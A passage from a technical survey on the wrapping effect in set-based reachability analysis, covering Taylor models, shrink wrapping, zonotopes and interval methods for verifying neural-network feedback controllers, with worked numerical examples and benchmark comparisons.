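|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 variables, 6 steps | Adaptive polytopes | 74 | 10.0 |
| | Reach-LP, guided partitioning | 24 | 1.1 |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables, 12 steps | Adaptive polytopes | 426 | 214 |
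| | Reach-LP, guided partitioning | 144 | 18.8 |

The adaptive sets for the double integrator were considerably tighter, especially at later steps. But these experiments changed both the directions and how offsets were computed, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the directions. Entesari and Fazlyab also warn that, in the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension of the initial set.

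### Mixed-integer programs that return boxes

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. It can represent a ReLU network exactly, using one binary variable per neuron to record whether that neuron is on or off. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) combines this encoding with piecewise linear bounds on a nonlinear plant. Its tool, OvertPoly, places a grid over the current set, bounds each nonlinear function at the grid points and joins the bounds into flat pieces. Further binary variables select the piece that contains the state.

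OvertPoly then minimises and maximises each state variable to form a box. This template update treats the network exactly, but it still discards the tilt of the set at every step. Akinwande and colleagues call this concrete reachability. Their alternative, symbolic reachability, encodes several steps in one optimisation problem and computes a box only after the last step. For a linear system, the box after k joint steps grows with |Aᵏ| instead of |A|ᵏ.

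Joint programs take a long time to solve. On the 50-step Unicycle benchmark, in which a network steers a simple car towards a goal, OvertPoly handled ten steps at a time. It finished in 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for the older tool OVERTVerify, but OvertPoly's final set had about 60 percent more volume. On a six-variable aircraft model, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit with three joint steps. OvertPoly stayed within the limit with 20, but its sets were several orders of magnitude larger.

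*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) shortens the forward computation by working backwards from the goal or the unsafe set for part of the time horizon. The method proves that the loop reaches its goal by showing that the forward enclosure lies inside a set of states from which every trajectory reaches the goal. It proves safety by showing that the forward enclosures avoid the unsafe set and that the last one also avoids an enclosure of all states from which the loop could still reach the unsafe set.

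For Unicycle, FABRIC uses 47 forward steps and three backward steps. It splits the forward steps into four joint programs of ten steps and one of seven, and still draws a box after each program. The backward sets are also boxes. Compared with OvertPoly's forward analysis alone, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for each property, and two to three times faster when proving both reaching and avoiding. On TORA, a simpler benchmark with a moving cart, it was slower for both properties, and on the aircraft model it was faster only for the avoid property. These comparisons measure time, not the size of the forward enclosures, so they do not show how much wrapping the shorter forward run prevents.

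CLIPPER, the 2026 tool by Akinwande and colleagues, replaces mixed-integer programs with fast linear bounds and a branch-and-bound search. By default it computes a box at each step. When a check fails, it can instead bound the state several steps later by linear functions of the initial state, and it can divide intermediate sets as well as the initial one. With 96 pieces each, dividing intermediate sets gave final volumes 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than dividing only the initial set.

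CLIPPER proved the Unicycle specification in 79 seconds, about 50 times faster than OvertPoly. The zonotope-based tool CORA took 13 seconds and returned a tighter set. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on both Navigation benchmarks, taking 265 seconds against 865 on the first and 7.4 against 105.5 on the second. Akinwande and colleagues think rotation is the likely reason, since the reachable sets in all three problems turn as the vehicle changes heading.

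### Exact sets for ReLU networks

Star sets, constrained zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes can represent the reachable sets of a linear plant with a ReLU controller without enclosing each set in a larger one at every step. A star set contains all points c + Vα, where c is the centre, V is a matrix and the parameter vector α satisfies given linear constraints. A linear map multiplies c and V and leaves the constraints unchanged, so rotations and shears cause no wrapping.

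A ReLU neuron divides the star into two. Take the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which contains every point ((α₁ + α₂)/2, (α₁ − α₂)/2) with both parameters between −1 and 1. Applying ReLU to the first coordinate gives two stars:

- Where α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, the neuron is on. The tool adds this inequality to the constraints and leaves c and V unchanged.
- Where α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, the neuron is off. The tool adds this inequality and sets the first coordinate to zero by clearing the first row of c and V.

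The first star is the right half of the diamond, and the second is the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Their union is exactly the image. The tool can also write the state and input as functions of the same α, which preserves the link between them. But every neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of stars.

Constrained zonotopes are zonotopes whose coefficients βᵢ must also satisfy linear equations. They can represent any bounded polytope, and intersecting one with a half-space adds one generator and one equation. Each piece of a ReLU network's image is therefore a constrained zonotope, but the whole image may require many of them. A single hybrid zonotope can represent the whole image, but its description grows with every control cycle.

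To limit this growth, a tool can replace several pieces with one convex set, relax binary coefficients to continuous ones, or remove generators and constraints. Each generally adds points to the set. If the tool uses the simpler set only to check for unsafe states, the extra points affect only that check. But if it starts the next step from that set, the dynamics carry the extra points forward, and the next simplification must enclose them too. Order reduction of ordinary zonotopes has the same effect.

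Simplifying the set less often reduces wrapping, but less than proportionally. Suppose each step rotates the state by 1 degree. If the tool encloses the set in a box after every step, the box grows 480-fold per full turn. If it computes the set exactly for ten steps before each enclosure, the box still grows 199-fold per turn, the same as if it were redrawn after every 10-degree rotation.

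## What do Taylor models remove, and what stays in their remainder?

Boxes, ellipsoids, zonotopes and template polytopes are all convex, so they fit badly once a nonlinear plant has bent the set of states into a crescent. A Taylor model can represent the curved shape because it describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial conditions, plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error.

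Neher and colleagues give the example of eˣ for x between −ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.69. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 is off by at most 0.112 on this range, so 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112] is a Taylor model of order 2. To add or multiply Taylor models, a program adds or multiplies the polynomials symbolically, which lets equal terms cancel. It puts terms above the chosen order and all rounding errors into the remainder, which it computes with interval arithmetic.

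Neumaier traces such polynomials with error bounds to work by Lanford around 1980. Martin Berz and his group, including Kyoko Makino, popularised them under the name Taylor models from 1996 and implemented them in COSY INFINITY, a software package designed for beam physics.

### One integration step

Neher and colleagues explain the method with the system u̇ = v, v̇ = u². At the start, u lies within 0.05 of 1 and v within 0.05 of −1. An interval solver would store these two ranges. A Taylor model solver writes u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where the offsets a and b lie in [−0.05, 0.05], and keeps a and b as symbols throughout. The example uses order 3 and a step of 0.1.

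The solver first finds the polynomial by Picard iteration: it inserts a guess for the solution into the right-hand side of the equations and integrates over time. With the constant guess u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, the first round gives

u = 1 + a + (−1 + b)τ
v = −1 + b + (1 + a)²τ,

where τ is the time since the start of the step. After two more rounds, and after dropping terms above third order, the solver has its polynomial.

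Next it needs a remainder. It guesses an interval for each variable, inserts the polynomial plus these intervals into the same integrals, and checks that the result lies inside the polynomial plus the intervals. If so, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the Taylor model contains every solution, much as in Moore's test for a crude enclosure. At τ = 0.1 the result is

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079]
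v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a² + [−0.000176, 0.000161].

The linear terms alone would turn the initial square into a parallelogram. The term 0.1a² bends it, although so far by only 0.00025.

The second step starts from these expressions, so its result is again a polynomial in the original offsets. The coefficient of a² in v grows from 0.1 to 0.202, and terms in ab and b² appear. The remainders also widen, from 0.00013 to 0.00028 for u and from 0.00034 to 0.00066 for v. In this simple version of the method they cannot shrink, because each new remainder must contain both the old one and the new error. After two steps they are still less than half a percent as wide as the set.

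### What a curved enclosure gains

A stronger bend shows the benefit more clearly. Adding x² to y turns the box with x between −1 and 1 and y between −0.1 and 0.1 into a crescent of area 0.4. Any convex set that contains the crescent has an area of at least 1.73, more than four times as much. Such a set also includes the point (0, 1), although no state in the crescent with x = 0 has y above 0.1.

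Suppose the next step subtracts x². The true set returns to the original box, which is 0.2 tall, but the convex enclosure becomes a region 1.2 tall. A Taylor model represents the crescent as x = a, y = b + a², with no remainder apart from rounding. Subtracting x² gives y = b + a² − a² = b, so the model recovers the box exactly.

In a test on u̇ = v, v̇ = u², Neher and colleagues compared Lohner's interval program AWA with a Taylor model solver based on COSY INFINITY. Both used order 18 and QR coordinates. The enclosures were of similar quality at first, but AWA's began to grow rapidly near time 2.8, and the program stopped at 3.75. The Taylor model solver was still producing usable curved sets at time 6, which Neher and colleagues attribute to its nonconvex enclosures.

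*Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) reports a similar contrast on a predator–prey model. With an initial uncertainty of ±0.05 in each population, three Taylor model solvers could complete one population cycle, but AWA could not.

The polynomials take a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to multiply. Neumaier notes that a polynomial of degree d in n variables can have as many as (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. With six variables and degree 10, that is up to 8,008 coefficients for each state variable.

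### Neumaier's objection

Berz claimed that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". In 2002, Neumaier called this claim unfounded because the remainder is still a box.

His argument uses the linear recursion yₖ₊₁ = Ayₖ + b. Here the Taylor model has the form c + Bs + e, where c is the centre, s is the vector of initial offsets, B is a matrix and e is an unknown error from a box with half-widths r. One step turns this into

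(Ac + b) + ABs + Ae.

The program updates the centre and the matrix B without enclosing anything, so the polynomial part can rotate and shear without wrapping error. But the program must enclose the mapped remainder Ae in a new upright box, whose half-widths are at least |A|r, where r is the vector of the old box's half-widths. The remainder therefore follows the same |A|ᵏ law as an ordinary box.

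The Taylor model helps on such a system because its box starts small. Under 45-degree rotations, a box of side 0.1 is more than 1 wide after 7 steps, while a remainder of width 10⁻¹⁰ takes 67 steps to exceed that width. Making the initial remainder a thousand times smaller adds only 20 steps.

Neher and colleagues observed the same failure. They ran an untreated Taylor model on a three-dimensional rotation for 100 time units, starting from intervals of width 0.002. The final enclosure of the first variable was about 10³⁷ wide. For this system, boxes redrawn at very short steps grow like e^(1.14t), a factor of about 5·10⁴⁹ over the run, so an early error of about 10⁻¹³ is enough to explain the final width.

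Neumaier credits Taylor models with greatly reducing the wrapping caused by nonlinearity, which occurs in methods like AWA because they have to enclose bent sets in parallelepipeds. He argues that the remainder needs the same kinds of remedy as the boxes of traditional solvers, and Berz and Makino had already started to use one when he wrote.

### Shrink wrapping

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder at the end of a step by enlarging the polynomial part until it covers the remainder as well. Neher and colleagues work through an example with a and b between −1 and 1:

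U = 2 + 4a + ½a² + [−0.2, 0.2]
V = 1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1]

1. Set aside the constants 2 and 1.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients, which here means dividing U by 4 and V by 3. This gives a + a²/8 + [−0.05, 0.05] and b + ab/3 + [−0.034, 0.034].
3. Bound the rest. The nonlinear terms are at most s = 1/3 in size, their partial derivatives at most t = 1/3, and the remainders at most d = 0.05.
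4. Compute the factor q. For two variables it is 1 + d/((1 − t)(1 − s)), which gives 1 + 0.05/(4/9) = 89/80, or 1.1125.
5. Multiply every coefficient of the original polynomials except the constants by q, and delete the remainders.

The result is U = 2 + 4.45a + 0.556a² and V = 1 + 3.34b + 1.11ab. Without the nonlinear terms, a factor of 1.05 would have been enough.

The enlarged set contains extra states, but the next step can transform the whole set symbolically. Bünger illustrates the benefit by squaring the quantity x + [−0.1, 0.1] for x in [−1, 1]. Ordinary Taylor model multiplication gives the range [−0.21, 1.21] because it treats the remainders of the two factors as independent. Shrink wrapping first replaces the quantity with 1.1x, whose square has the correct range [0, 1.21].

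### Bünger's correction

Makino and Berz published a theorem in 2003 stating that the enlarged polynomial always covers the original Taylor model. Bünger found that it is false. One of his counterexamples is the polynomial map

(x₁, x₂ + 0.1(x₁² − x₂²)), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1,

and a remainder of ±0.005 in each coordinate. The formula gives q ≈ 1.007. The original set contains the point (0.995, 1.005), which one obtains from x₁ = x₂ = 1 by adding −0.005 and 0.005. To reach this point, the enlarged polynomial would need x₁ ≈ 0.988 and x₂ ≈ 1.0005, but x₂ may not exceed 1.

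The original proof uses a small box inside the set. Multiplying by q moves the box's edges outwards, and from this the proof derives that the boundary of the whole set moves outwards at least as far in every coordinate direction. This does not follow when the boundary is curved. In the counterexample, the upper edge rises towards its corners. Enlarging the set moves each corner sideways as well as up, so the part of the edge that ends up above the old corner comes from slightly further in, where the edge was lower.

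The miss is tiny here, but a verified solver has to cover every solution. Bünger also gives counterexamples with arbitrarily small nonlinear terms and remainders, so the theorem would still be false if it were restricted to nearly linear cases.

His correction stretches the domain of the polynomial instead of its values. It replaces p(x) with p(qx), using a separate factor for each variable, and bounds the derivatives of the nonlinear terms over the stretched domain. If the factors are large enough compared with these bounds and the remainder, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that the new set covers the old one. In the example of Neher and colleagues, stretching a by a factor of 1.07 and b by a factor of 1.10 is enough. The original factor of 89/80 also works there, although the theorem behind it is wrong.

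Bünger points out that the solvers COSY-VI and RIOT used the original version of shrink wrapping, so their results may not be rigorous. His own program, verifyode, uses the corrected version but does not apply it if any factor exceeds 1.01.

Both versions multiply the remainder by the inverse of the linear part, so they fail in the same cases as the parallelepiped method. In some of these cases, Bünger suggests enclosing the whole Taylor model in a parallelepiped, but this loses the curved shape.

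Neumaier notes that shrink wrapping also removes the link between each initial state and its final state, which some applications need. Once a solver uses it, a and b are no longer the offsets of actual initial states, only parameters of a larger set.

### Preconditioning

Berz and Makino's second remedy imitates Lohner's QR method by splitting the Taylor model into a left model and a right model. The left model describes a simple, well-shaped set in new variables, and the right model expresses these variables in terms of the initial offsets. Substituting the right model into the left one gives the current state. The solver integrates only the left model, because substituting for its variables before or after integration gives the same result.

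In the example u̇ = v, v̇ = u², Neher and colleagues do this after the first step. With a and b rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the linear part of the Taylor model is the matrix [[0.0505, 0.005], [0.0095, 0.0505]]. Its QR decomposition gives a matrix Q that rotates the plane by about 11 degrees. The new left model is the centre plus Q applied to two new variables p and q, and the right model is

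p = 0.0514a + 0.0143b + 0.00005a² + remainder
q = 0.0487b + 0.00025a² + remainder.

The solver bounds p by ±0.0658 and q by ±0.0492, so the next step starts from a rectangle tilted by 11 degrees. The bend and the old remainder stay in the right model. When the solver inserts the right model after the second step, it recovers the same curved polynomial as before, apart from rounding.

For a linear system, the remainder in the right model then grows exactly like the error box in the QR method. If the solver keeps the full linear part in the left model instead of only Q, it obtains the parallelepiped method. Neher and colleagues tested the variants on three linear systems for 100 time units, each time starting from intervals of width 0.002. The table gives the final width for the first variable:

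| Eigenvalues of the system | Untreated | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1/2, −3/4 (contraction) | 7·10²² | 3·10¹¹¹ | 0.0017 |
| 0, ±i (rotation) | 2·10³⁷ | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| −1/2, ±i (both) | 2·10⁴⁴ | 3·10¹⁰⁷ | 0.0027 |

Shrink wrapping works for the pure rotation and fails whenever one direction contracts faster than another. The untreated Taylor model fails on the pure contraction, although AWA's simplest interval method succeeded there. Neher and colleagues say the reason for this difference is not clear.

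On linear systems, Taylor models had no advantage over ordinary intervals with QR coordinates. AWA, which uses such intervals, produced the same enclosures as the Taylor models to the digits shown, and it needed 449 steps for the rotation, while the Taylor models needed 3,546.

Preconditioning also has a drawback on nonlinear systems, because the remainder has to be valid on the whole tilted rectangle, which is larger than the set itself. In the worked example, the remainder for u after two steps is 0.00076 wide, compared with 0.00028 without preconditioning. Neher and colleagues report that the benefit appears only after several more steps. They did not determine which left model is best or how the remainder behaves in general when the dynamics are nonlinear.

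Bünger's comparison on the orbit of the asteroid 1997 XF11 shows how much this matters over long time spans. COSY-VI with shrink wrapping alone could not complete 5.5 years. With QR preconditioning and blunting, an adjustment for nearly singular matrices, it reached 23 years. AWA broke down after about 7.4 years, and Bünger's program, without preconditioning, reached about 7.6. At 5.5 years, AWA's bound on one coordinate was six times as wide as that of the preconditioned COSY-VI, but AWA took 5 seconds and COSY-VI took almost an hour.

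### Symbolic remainders

QR preconditioning still boxes the remainder at every step, but in better coordinates. The reachability tool Flow* and several later tools can postpone the boxing. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea for a box I that passes through the linear maps A₁, …, Aₘ. The tool stores I, computes the product Aₘ⋯A₁, and applies it to I only at the end, instead of boxing the image after each map. The half-widths then grow with |Aₘ⋯A₁| instead of |Aₘ|⋯|A₁|.

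A new error box J arises at every step, so the tool needs a list. At each step it

- multiplies every matrix on the list by the new linear map,
- adds the new box J to the list, with the identity matrix, and
- boxes each entry separately and adds the results, if it needs a bound on the total.

The boxes from the last operation never replace the entries on the list, so their surplus doesn't enter the next step. If each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees and adds an error of half-width ε, the symbolic remainder has a half-width of about 97ε after 80 steps, while a remainder boxed at every step reaches 2.7·10¹²ε.

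The list is a zonotope without order reduction, so memory grows linearly with the number of steps and the number of matrix products grows quadratically. If the tool limits the list's length, it has to box old entries, and wrapping returns.

POLAR-Express uses the same technique inside a neural network, where each layer applies a new linear map to the remainder. According to *POLAR* (2021), which describes the tool's first version, this requires one extra array for the matrices and another for the intervals. The running time becomes quadratic rather than linear in the number of layers.

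Only linear maps can go on the list. Wang and colleagues therefore split each polynomial into its linear terms and the rest. They apply the linear terms to the stored remainder symbolically and evaluate the other terms with the boxed remainder. Consider the map x + x²/2 for x in [−0.1, 0.1] with a remainder of ±0.001. The linear term passes on the ±0.001 without boxing it. The quadratic term adds an error of up to about 0.0001, which goes into a new box. This new error is a tenth of the old one, but it would be as large if x ranged up to ±1. Symbolic remainders thus work best when the set is small enough for the linear terms to dominate.

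Chen and Sankaranarayanan write in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that different choices of time step, polynomial order and other options in their own tool, Flow*, also lead to vastly different speeds and errors.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope combines the curved shape of a Taylor model with the generators of a zonotope. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In a polynomial zonotope, several generators can share coefficients, and a generator's multiplier can be a product of powers such as α₁² or α₁α₂. The crescent from the earlier example consists of all points

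α(1, 0) + α²(0, 1) + β(0, 0.1),

with α and β between −1 and 1. The shared coefficient α makes the set curved, because the first two generators can't vary independently.

Linear maps and Minkowski sums cause no wrapping with polynomial zonotopes, just as with ordinary zonotopes. Polynomial maps are also exact, but they create many new generators. A tool can therefore approximate a plant's dynamics by polynomials instead of linear functions, which gives tighter enclosures (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019). New errors enter as generators with their own coefficients, so they keep their directions, as symbolic remainders do.

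Wang and colleagues distinguish Taylor models from polynomial zonotopes by what their variables mean. A Taylor model's variables are the initial conditions, so it links each final state to its initial state. The variables of a polynomial zonotope need not have this meaning, and the set may describe only where the states are.

The number of generators grows with every step, so tools have to reduce polynomial zonotopes too. A simple method replaces surplus generators with a box that has independent coefficients. In the crescent, α² lies between 0 and 1, so a tool could replace α²(0, 1) with (0, 0.5) + γ(0, 0.5), where γ is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. This turns the crescent into the box with x between −1 and 1 and y between −0.1 and 1.1. The box has an area of 2.4, which is six times the crescent's area and also larger than the convex hull's.

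The reduction also destroys the link between x and y. If the next step subtracts x² from y, the terms α² and −α² cancel in the original set and leave a box 0.2 tall. In the reduced set they cannot cancel, and the result is 2.2 tall. Tools can limit the damage by reducing only small generators, but later steps cannot restore the link once an independent coefficient has replaced a shared one. Taylor models lose shape in the same way whenever a term exceeds the chosen order and moves into the remainder.

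## Why does wrapping persist when a neural network closes the loop?

Taylor models and zonotopes can carry a set through many steps of a plant without putting a new box around it. When the controller is a neural network, many tools interrupt this process once per control cycle to pass the set to a separate verifier for the network. The set can lose its shape when it enters or leaves the verifier, and at several other points in the cycle.

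### Where a control cycle can re-enclose the set

Suppose a tool starts the cycle with a tilted or curved set of states.

1. At the network's input, a verifier such as CROWN needs a range for each state variable, so the tool draws a box around the set. If the tool uses this box only to bound the network and keeps the original set for the state, the bounds become looser but the set keeps its shape. If the box replaces the set, the shape is gone.

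2. Inside the network, the simplest verifiers draw a new box after every layer, as *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) does. Suppose two active ReLU neurons compute x₁ + x₂ + 5 and x₁ − x₂ + 5, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2x₁ + 10, which ranges over [8, 12]. Interval arithmetic gives [3, 7] for each neuron and [6, 14] for the sum, so wrapping can compound from layer to layer as well as from step to step. CROWN's linear bounds avoid this loss.

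3. When the tool combines state and input, keeping only an interval for the input causes dependency loss. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* adds the input to the state as an extra variable with derivative zero. This preserves the link between state and input only if the same symbols describe both.

4. During the plant's motion, a tool may re-enclose the set many times per cycle. In a vehicle test by Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, the controller acts every 0.25 seconds, but the solver advances the box in steps of 0.01 seconds, or 25 steps per cycle.

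5. When the description of the set becomes too large or too loose, the tool simplifies it. Order reduction of zonotopes is one example. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), which studies controllers that solve an optimisation problem instead of evaluating a network, describes another. It is a form of shrink wrapping that turns Taylor models into boxes. In high dimensions this adds a large error, so the paper resets the plant's variables and the controller's variables separately.

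Avoiding four of these losses is not enough if the fifth replaces the state set with a box in every cycle.

### Three growth rates for one loop

The double integrator, a common test problem, shows how large each loss is. Its state is an object's position and velocity, and its input is an acceleration held constant for one time unit. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses the version x → Ax + Bu with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = (0.5, 1).

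Suppose no neuron switches on or off anywhere in the current set. A ReLU network is then an affine function there, and its constant term only moves the set's centre. As an illustration, take u = Kx with K = (−0.5, −0.8), so the controller pushes against both position and velocity. Substituting this into the plant gives the closed-loop matrix

A + BK = [[0.75, 0.6], [−0.5, 0.2]].

Its eigenvalues are complex with magnitude 0.671. In suitable coordinates, each step rotates the state by about 45 degrees and shrinks it by about a third.

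A tool that knows this matrix but draws a new box at every step multiplies the half-widths by |A + BK|. A tool that bounds u separately adds the half-widths of Ax and Bu, so it multiplies them by |A| + |B||K|. The table starts from a box with half-widths (1, 1):

| Method | Matrix for the half-widths | Growth factor | Half-widths after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the true set at the end | \|(A + BK)²⁰\|, applied once | 0.671 | 0.00035 and 0.00036 |
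| New box around each closed-loop image | [[0.75, 0.6], [0.5, 0.2]] | 1.088 | 6.5 and 3.7 |
| Input bounded separately, new box at each step | [[1.25, 1.4], [0.5, 1.8]] | 2.406 | 48 million and 40 million |

Wrapping alone makes the enclosures of a strongly stable loop grow. Bounding the input separately is far worse, and no shape for the state set can fix this. Suppose a tool stores the states in a zonotope and never reduces it, but passes only the range of u to the plant. In this example, the boxes around its zonotopes have exactly the half-widths in the last row. The tool has in effect replaced the feedback with an unknown force that gets stronger as the set grows.

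### Neurons that switch inside the set

So far the network has been exactly linear. If a ReLU neuron's input ranges from a negative value l to a positive value h, the neuron switches inside the set, and the best linear upper bound leaves a gap of −lh/(h − l) at zero. For an input range of [−1, 3], the gap is 3/4. For a given width, the gap is largest when the range is centred on zero, at a quarter of the width.

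A lower bound with the same slope passes through the origin, so the tool can write the neuron's output as a linear term plus an unknown error between zero and the gap. Each cycle adds a new error, whose maximum is proportional to the width of the range. For smooth functions such as tanh, the error shrinks faster as the range narrows. If the second derivative is at most D in magnitude, a straight line between the endpoints of a range of width w is off by at most Dw²/8, so halving the width quarters this bound.

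We can add relaxation error to the double integrator without changing its true reachable sets. Let z = 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂, and build the controller from two neurons as u = −max(0, z) + max(0, −z), which equals the original control law, −z. If z ranges over [−h, h] and the tool relaxes each neuron separately, each output gets its own error between 0 and h/2. The tool therefore obtains u = −z plus an error of up to h/2 in either direction. For a box, this adds ½|B||K| to the matrix |A + BK|, giving [[0.875, 0.8], [0.75, 0.6]], with a growth factor of 1.52. After 20 steps, the half-widths are about 5,000 and 4,100.

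The next table gives the long-run growth factor for each combination:

| Treatment of the network | Zonotope, never reduced | New box at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear formula | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Two neurons, relaxed separately | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Output range only | 2.41 | 2.41 |

Relaxation error alone is enough to cancel the loop's contraction. Boxes make this worse because wrapping widens the range of z, which increases the relaxation error, and the next step then wraps that error too.

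A tool can avoid the gap by encoding the neuron exactly, but this makes the description of the set grow. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of its exact sets is proportional to the total number of switching neurons over all time steps. Relaxing all of these neurons tends to make the sets too conservative, so the paper scores them to decide which to relax.

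### Why small sets can converge while large ones diverge

A model with a single number captures much of this interaction. Let e be the width of the enclosure, and suppose each cycle changes it to

ae + ce².

The factor a covers every effect proportional to the width, including the loop's own contraction, wrapping, dependency loss and the gaps of ReLU neurons. The term ce² covers the errors from smooth nonlinear functions in the plant or the network.

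If a is less than 1, an enclosure of width e = (1 − a)/c keeps the same width. Narrower enclosures shrink toward zero, and wider ones grow without limit. With a = 0.8 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.2. An enclosure that starts with width 0.19 shrinks to 0.057 after 20 cycles, while one that starts at 0.21 grows to 44. Dividing the initial set into cells can therefore make a failing analysis succeed, if the cells are narrower than the threshold.

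If a is greater than 1, there is no threshold, and every enclosure with nonzero width eventually grows. Dividing the set only delays this growth. Halving the width of the cells delays it by about eight steps if the width grows by a factor of 1.09 per step, and by less than one step if the factor is 2.41. Everett and colleagues describe the build-up of error over many steps as an open challenge for their method, and suggest computing the sets for several steps at once.

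### Interval methods that keep the controller's slope

Boxes are fast to compute, and Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan studied in two papers how much of the loss a tool can avoid while still using them. They argue that a method that uses only the network's output range treats the controller as an adversary, because it allows the controller to push the state away from the target.

The earlier paper, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), sets up an embedding system, which is a set of differential equations for the lower and upper bounds of each state variable. For n state variables, solving these 2n equations once gives a box for every time. To keep all trajectories inside, each face of the box must move outwards at least as fast as any state on that face. The tool therefore only has to account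 for the controller's behaviour on the face itself, not elsewhere in the box.

The paper compares three ways of bounding the network. The first uses the network's output range over the whole box. The second computes linear bounds once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face. The third reruns the verifier for every face. For ReLU networks, the paper proves that each method gives boxes at least as tight as the one before. In a test with a simulated vehicle, the second method gave much smaller boxes than the first in about the same time. The third took much longer and improved the boxes only slightly.

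The later paper also combines the controller's slope with the plant's before bounding anything. It illustrates the difference with the plant

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂
ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

and the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The plant makes x₁ push x₂ up with strength 1, and the controller makes it push x₂ down with strength 3. The net effect has strength 2. A tool that bounds the two effects separately adds them and gets 4. For a box centred on the origin, the half-widths follow a linear differential equation, which gives these long-run rates:

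| Treatment of the controller | Matrix for the half-widths | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| True set, for comparison | | shrinks like e^(−3t) |
| Slopes combined first | [[−2, 1], [2, −5]] | shrinks like e^(−1.44t) |
| Controller bounded on each face | [[−2, 1], [4, −5]] | shrinks like e^(−t) |
| Controller's range over the whole box | [[−2, 1], [4, 1]] | grows like e^(2t) |

Jafarpour and colleagues use this example to look for boxes that no trajectory can leave. Using only the controller's range yields none, even though the plant is stable without any controller. The other two methods find such boxes, and combining the slopes first allows a wider choice of box proportions. The researchers also prove that for any linear plant, the boxes from combined slopes lie inside those from the face-by-face method.

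For a nonlinear plant, the tool replaces the fixed matrices with bounds on the partial derivatives over the current box. It expands the plant's equations around the lowest corner of the box instead of the midpoint. No state then has a negative deviation, so the choice of which of the network's linear bounds to insert is fixed in advance. The derivative bounds loosen as the box grows. In a test with a bicycle model, combining the slopes was more accurate over short times but lost accuracy later. The tool can intersect the boxes from the two methods to get a tighter result than either gives alone.

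Under zero-order hold, the input depends on the state at the last sampling time, while the plant's own terms depend on the current state. The two slopes therefore no longer combine exactly, and the tool must bound the difference.

Combining slopes removes dependency loss between plant and controller, but it does not stop wrapping. In the table above, the boxes shrink less than half as fast as the true set, and for the double integrator they grow by 1.09 per step. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that even the tightest bounds on each face can leave an error proportional to the initial set's width. Bounds based on derivatives have a quadratic error for a single function evaluation, but wrapping can make the error proportional again over time.

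### What the interval experiments found

Jafarpour and colleagues implemented both methods in a tool called ReachMM. On the double integrator with a small ReLU controller, ReachMM divided the set adaptively and took 1.8 seconds to compute five steps, with a final area of 0.0099. Reach-LP, with 16 initial partitions, took 3.1 seconds and gave an area of 0.010. The two tools use equivalent bounds for linear plants and boxes, so ReachMM's advantage comes from how it divides the set. Five steps are too few to show much about long-run growth.

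The interval methods scale well with the number of variables. For a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, over a 1.5-second horizon, the face-by-face method took 2.4 seconds to run and the combined slopes took 46 seconds. The Taylor model tool POLAR took 71 minutes, although its version of the problem left out the disturbances and the limits on acceleration.

ReachMM verified three benchmarks from the 2022 ARCH-COMP, including an adaptive cruise controller in 0.4 seconds. For another, TORA, Jafarpour and colleagues added x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as extra variables, whose bounds cut the corners off the box in the plane of x₁ and x₂. This run took 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for POLAR. They report that they could not verify the other benchmarks because of long time horizons and the build-up of excess error.

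### When contraction outpaces wrapping

Boxes can stay small without special treatment if the loop contracts strongly enough. For a linear loop in discrete time, the condition is that the spectral radius of |A + BK| is less than 1. If each step rotates the plane by θ and shrinks it by a factor s, the condition becomes s(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) < 1. Any s below 1/√2 (about 0.707) satisfies this for every θ.

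The double integrator has s = 0.671, yet its boxes grow because they are drawn in position and velocity coordinates. In the coordinates p = x₁ and q = 0.58x₁ + 1.27x₂, the loop only rotates and shrinks the state, and redrawn boxes shrink by about 5 percent per step. This is too little to offset much relaxation error, and with the two relaxed neurons from before, boxes in p and q grow by a factor of 1.38.

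Harapanahalli and colleagues derive a more general condition, which also covers nonlinear plants. They assume for simplicity that the controller acts continuously. At time t, the distance between the bounds of the box and any true trajectory inside it is at most

e^(ct)·w₀ + (e^(ct) − 1)/c · (ℓ₁ν + ℓ₂d).

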